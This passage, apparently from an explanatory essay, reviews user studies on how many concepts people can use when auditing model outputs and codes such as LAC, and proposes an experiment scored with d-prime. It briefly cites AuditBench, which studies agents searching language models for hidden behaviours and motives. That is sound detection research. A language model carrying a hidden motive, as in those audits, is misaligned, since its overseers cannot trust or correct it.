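| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 57% | 64% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60% |

Explanations with more concepts took participants more time without improving their guesses, and even those with eight concepts did little better than example images. When participants could choose how many concepts an explanation should use, only 6% wanted 64.

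Between 16 and 32 concepts, each extra concept added about 1.2 seconds. At that rate, checking 47 labels would take a little over a minute, and an auditor comparing a source with an output has two lists to check. LAC's labels may take longer, since each has at least five possible values instead of two ("present" or "absent").

Software could reduce this load by showing only the labels that differ between the two sounds. In Rossi and Rodolà's first experiment, this would have left about 12 to read. The 24 labels for frequency bands would also be easier to read as a graph. Ross and colleagues suggest that learned representations with 100 numbers may be inherently too much for a person's working memory, unless only a few of the numbers matter at a time.

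### Experts, beginners and software agents

Rossi and Rodolà write that "users" can audit LAC, but elsewhere they more cautiously call its code "intelligible to experts". An audio engineer will know what a spectral centroid is, but even experts need the glossary to read LAC's labels correctly.

The user studies don't show how much expertise matters. Furby and colleagues tested 12 people with expertise in dermatology, who diagnosed skin conditions with a model that used 22 clinical concepts. Those who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful difference. These results can't be compared directly with those of the blackjack study, which used a different task and had players ranging from novice to skilled. A proper test would give experts and beginners the same sounds and descriptions.

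Software agents may be the most natural readers of LAC, since language models already write and decode its sentences. An agent can compare two lists of 47 labels without getting tired, but longer lists cause problems for agents too. *AuditBench* (2026) describes tools for agents that look for hidden behaviours in language models. One tool starts with the 50 most active SAE entries at each position in a text. That is so many that another model first removes those it classifies as low-level or merely syntactic. A filter like this could easily have removed the double colons that Dugan and colleagues found.

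Natural language autoencoders helped agents find a language model's hidden motive, but this doesn't show that a person would succeed with the same descriptions.

### The comparison that nobody seems to have run

Researchers have compared well-organised latents with tangled ones, visible formulas with hidden ones, and classifiers' answers with and without named concepts. None of the studies above had one group use a readable code and another use a learned latent with interpretation tools to find out what a generative model had preserved or altered.

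For sound, an experimenter could use pairs of recordings, leaving the second recording unchanged in some pairs and making known changes to it in others, such as a slower attack or added noise. One group would only hear the recordings, and the others would also get a table of measurements, a pair of LAC sentences, or labels from a probe or SAE. Using the same pairs for everyone would separate the effect of the description from the quality of a particular model's output.

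The score should count false alarms as well as missed changes, because someone who reports that everything has changed will never miss anything. A standard measure is

*d*′ = *z*(share of real changes reported) − *z*(share of unchanged properties reported as changed)

where *z* converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. An auditor who catches 80% of changes with 30% false alarms scores about 1.4. One who catches only 70% but has 10% false alarms scores about 1.8, and is the better judge of what changed.

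Such an experiment would need about 220 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 55% and 68% in the email study. A few hundred participants who each judged several pairs should be enough.
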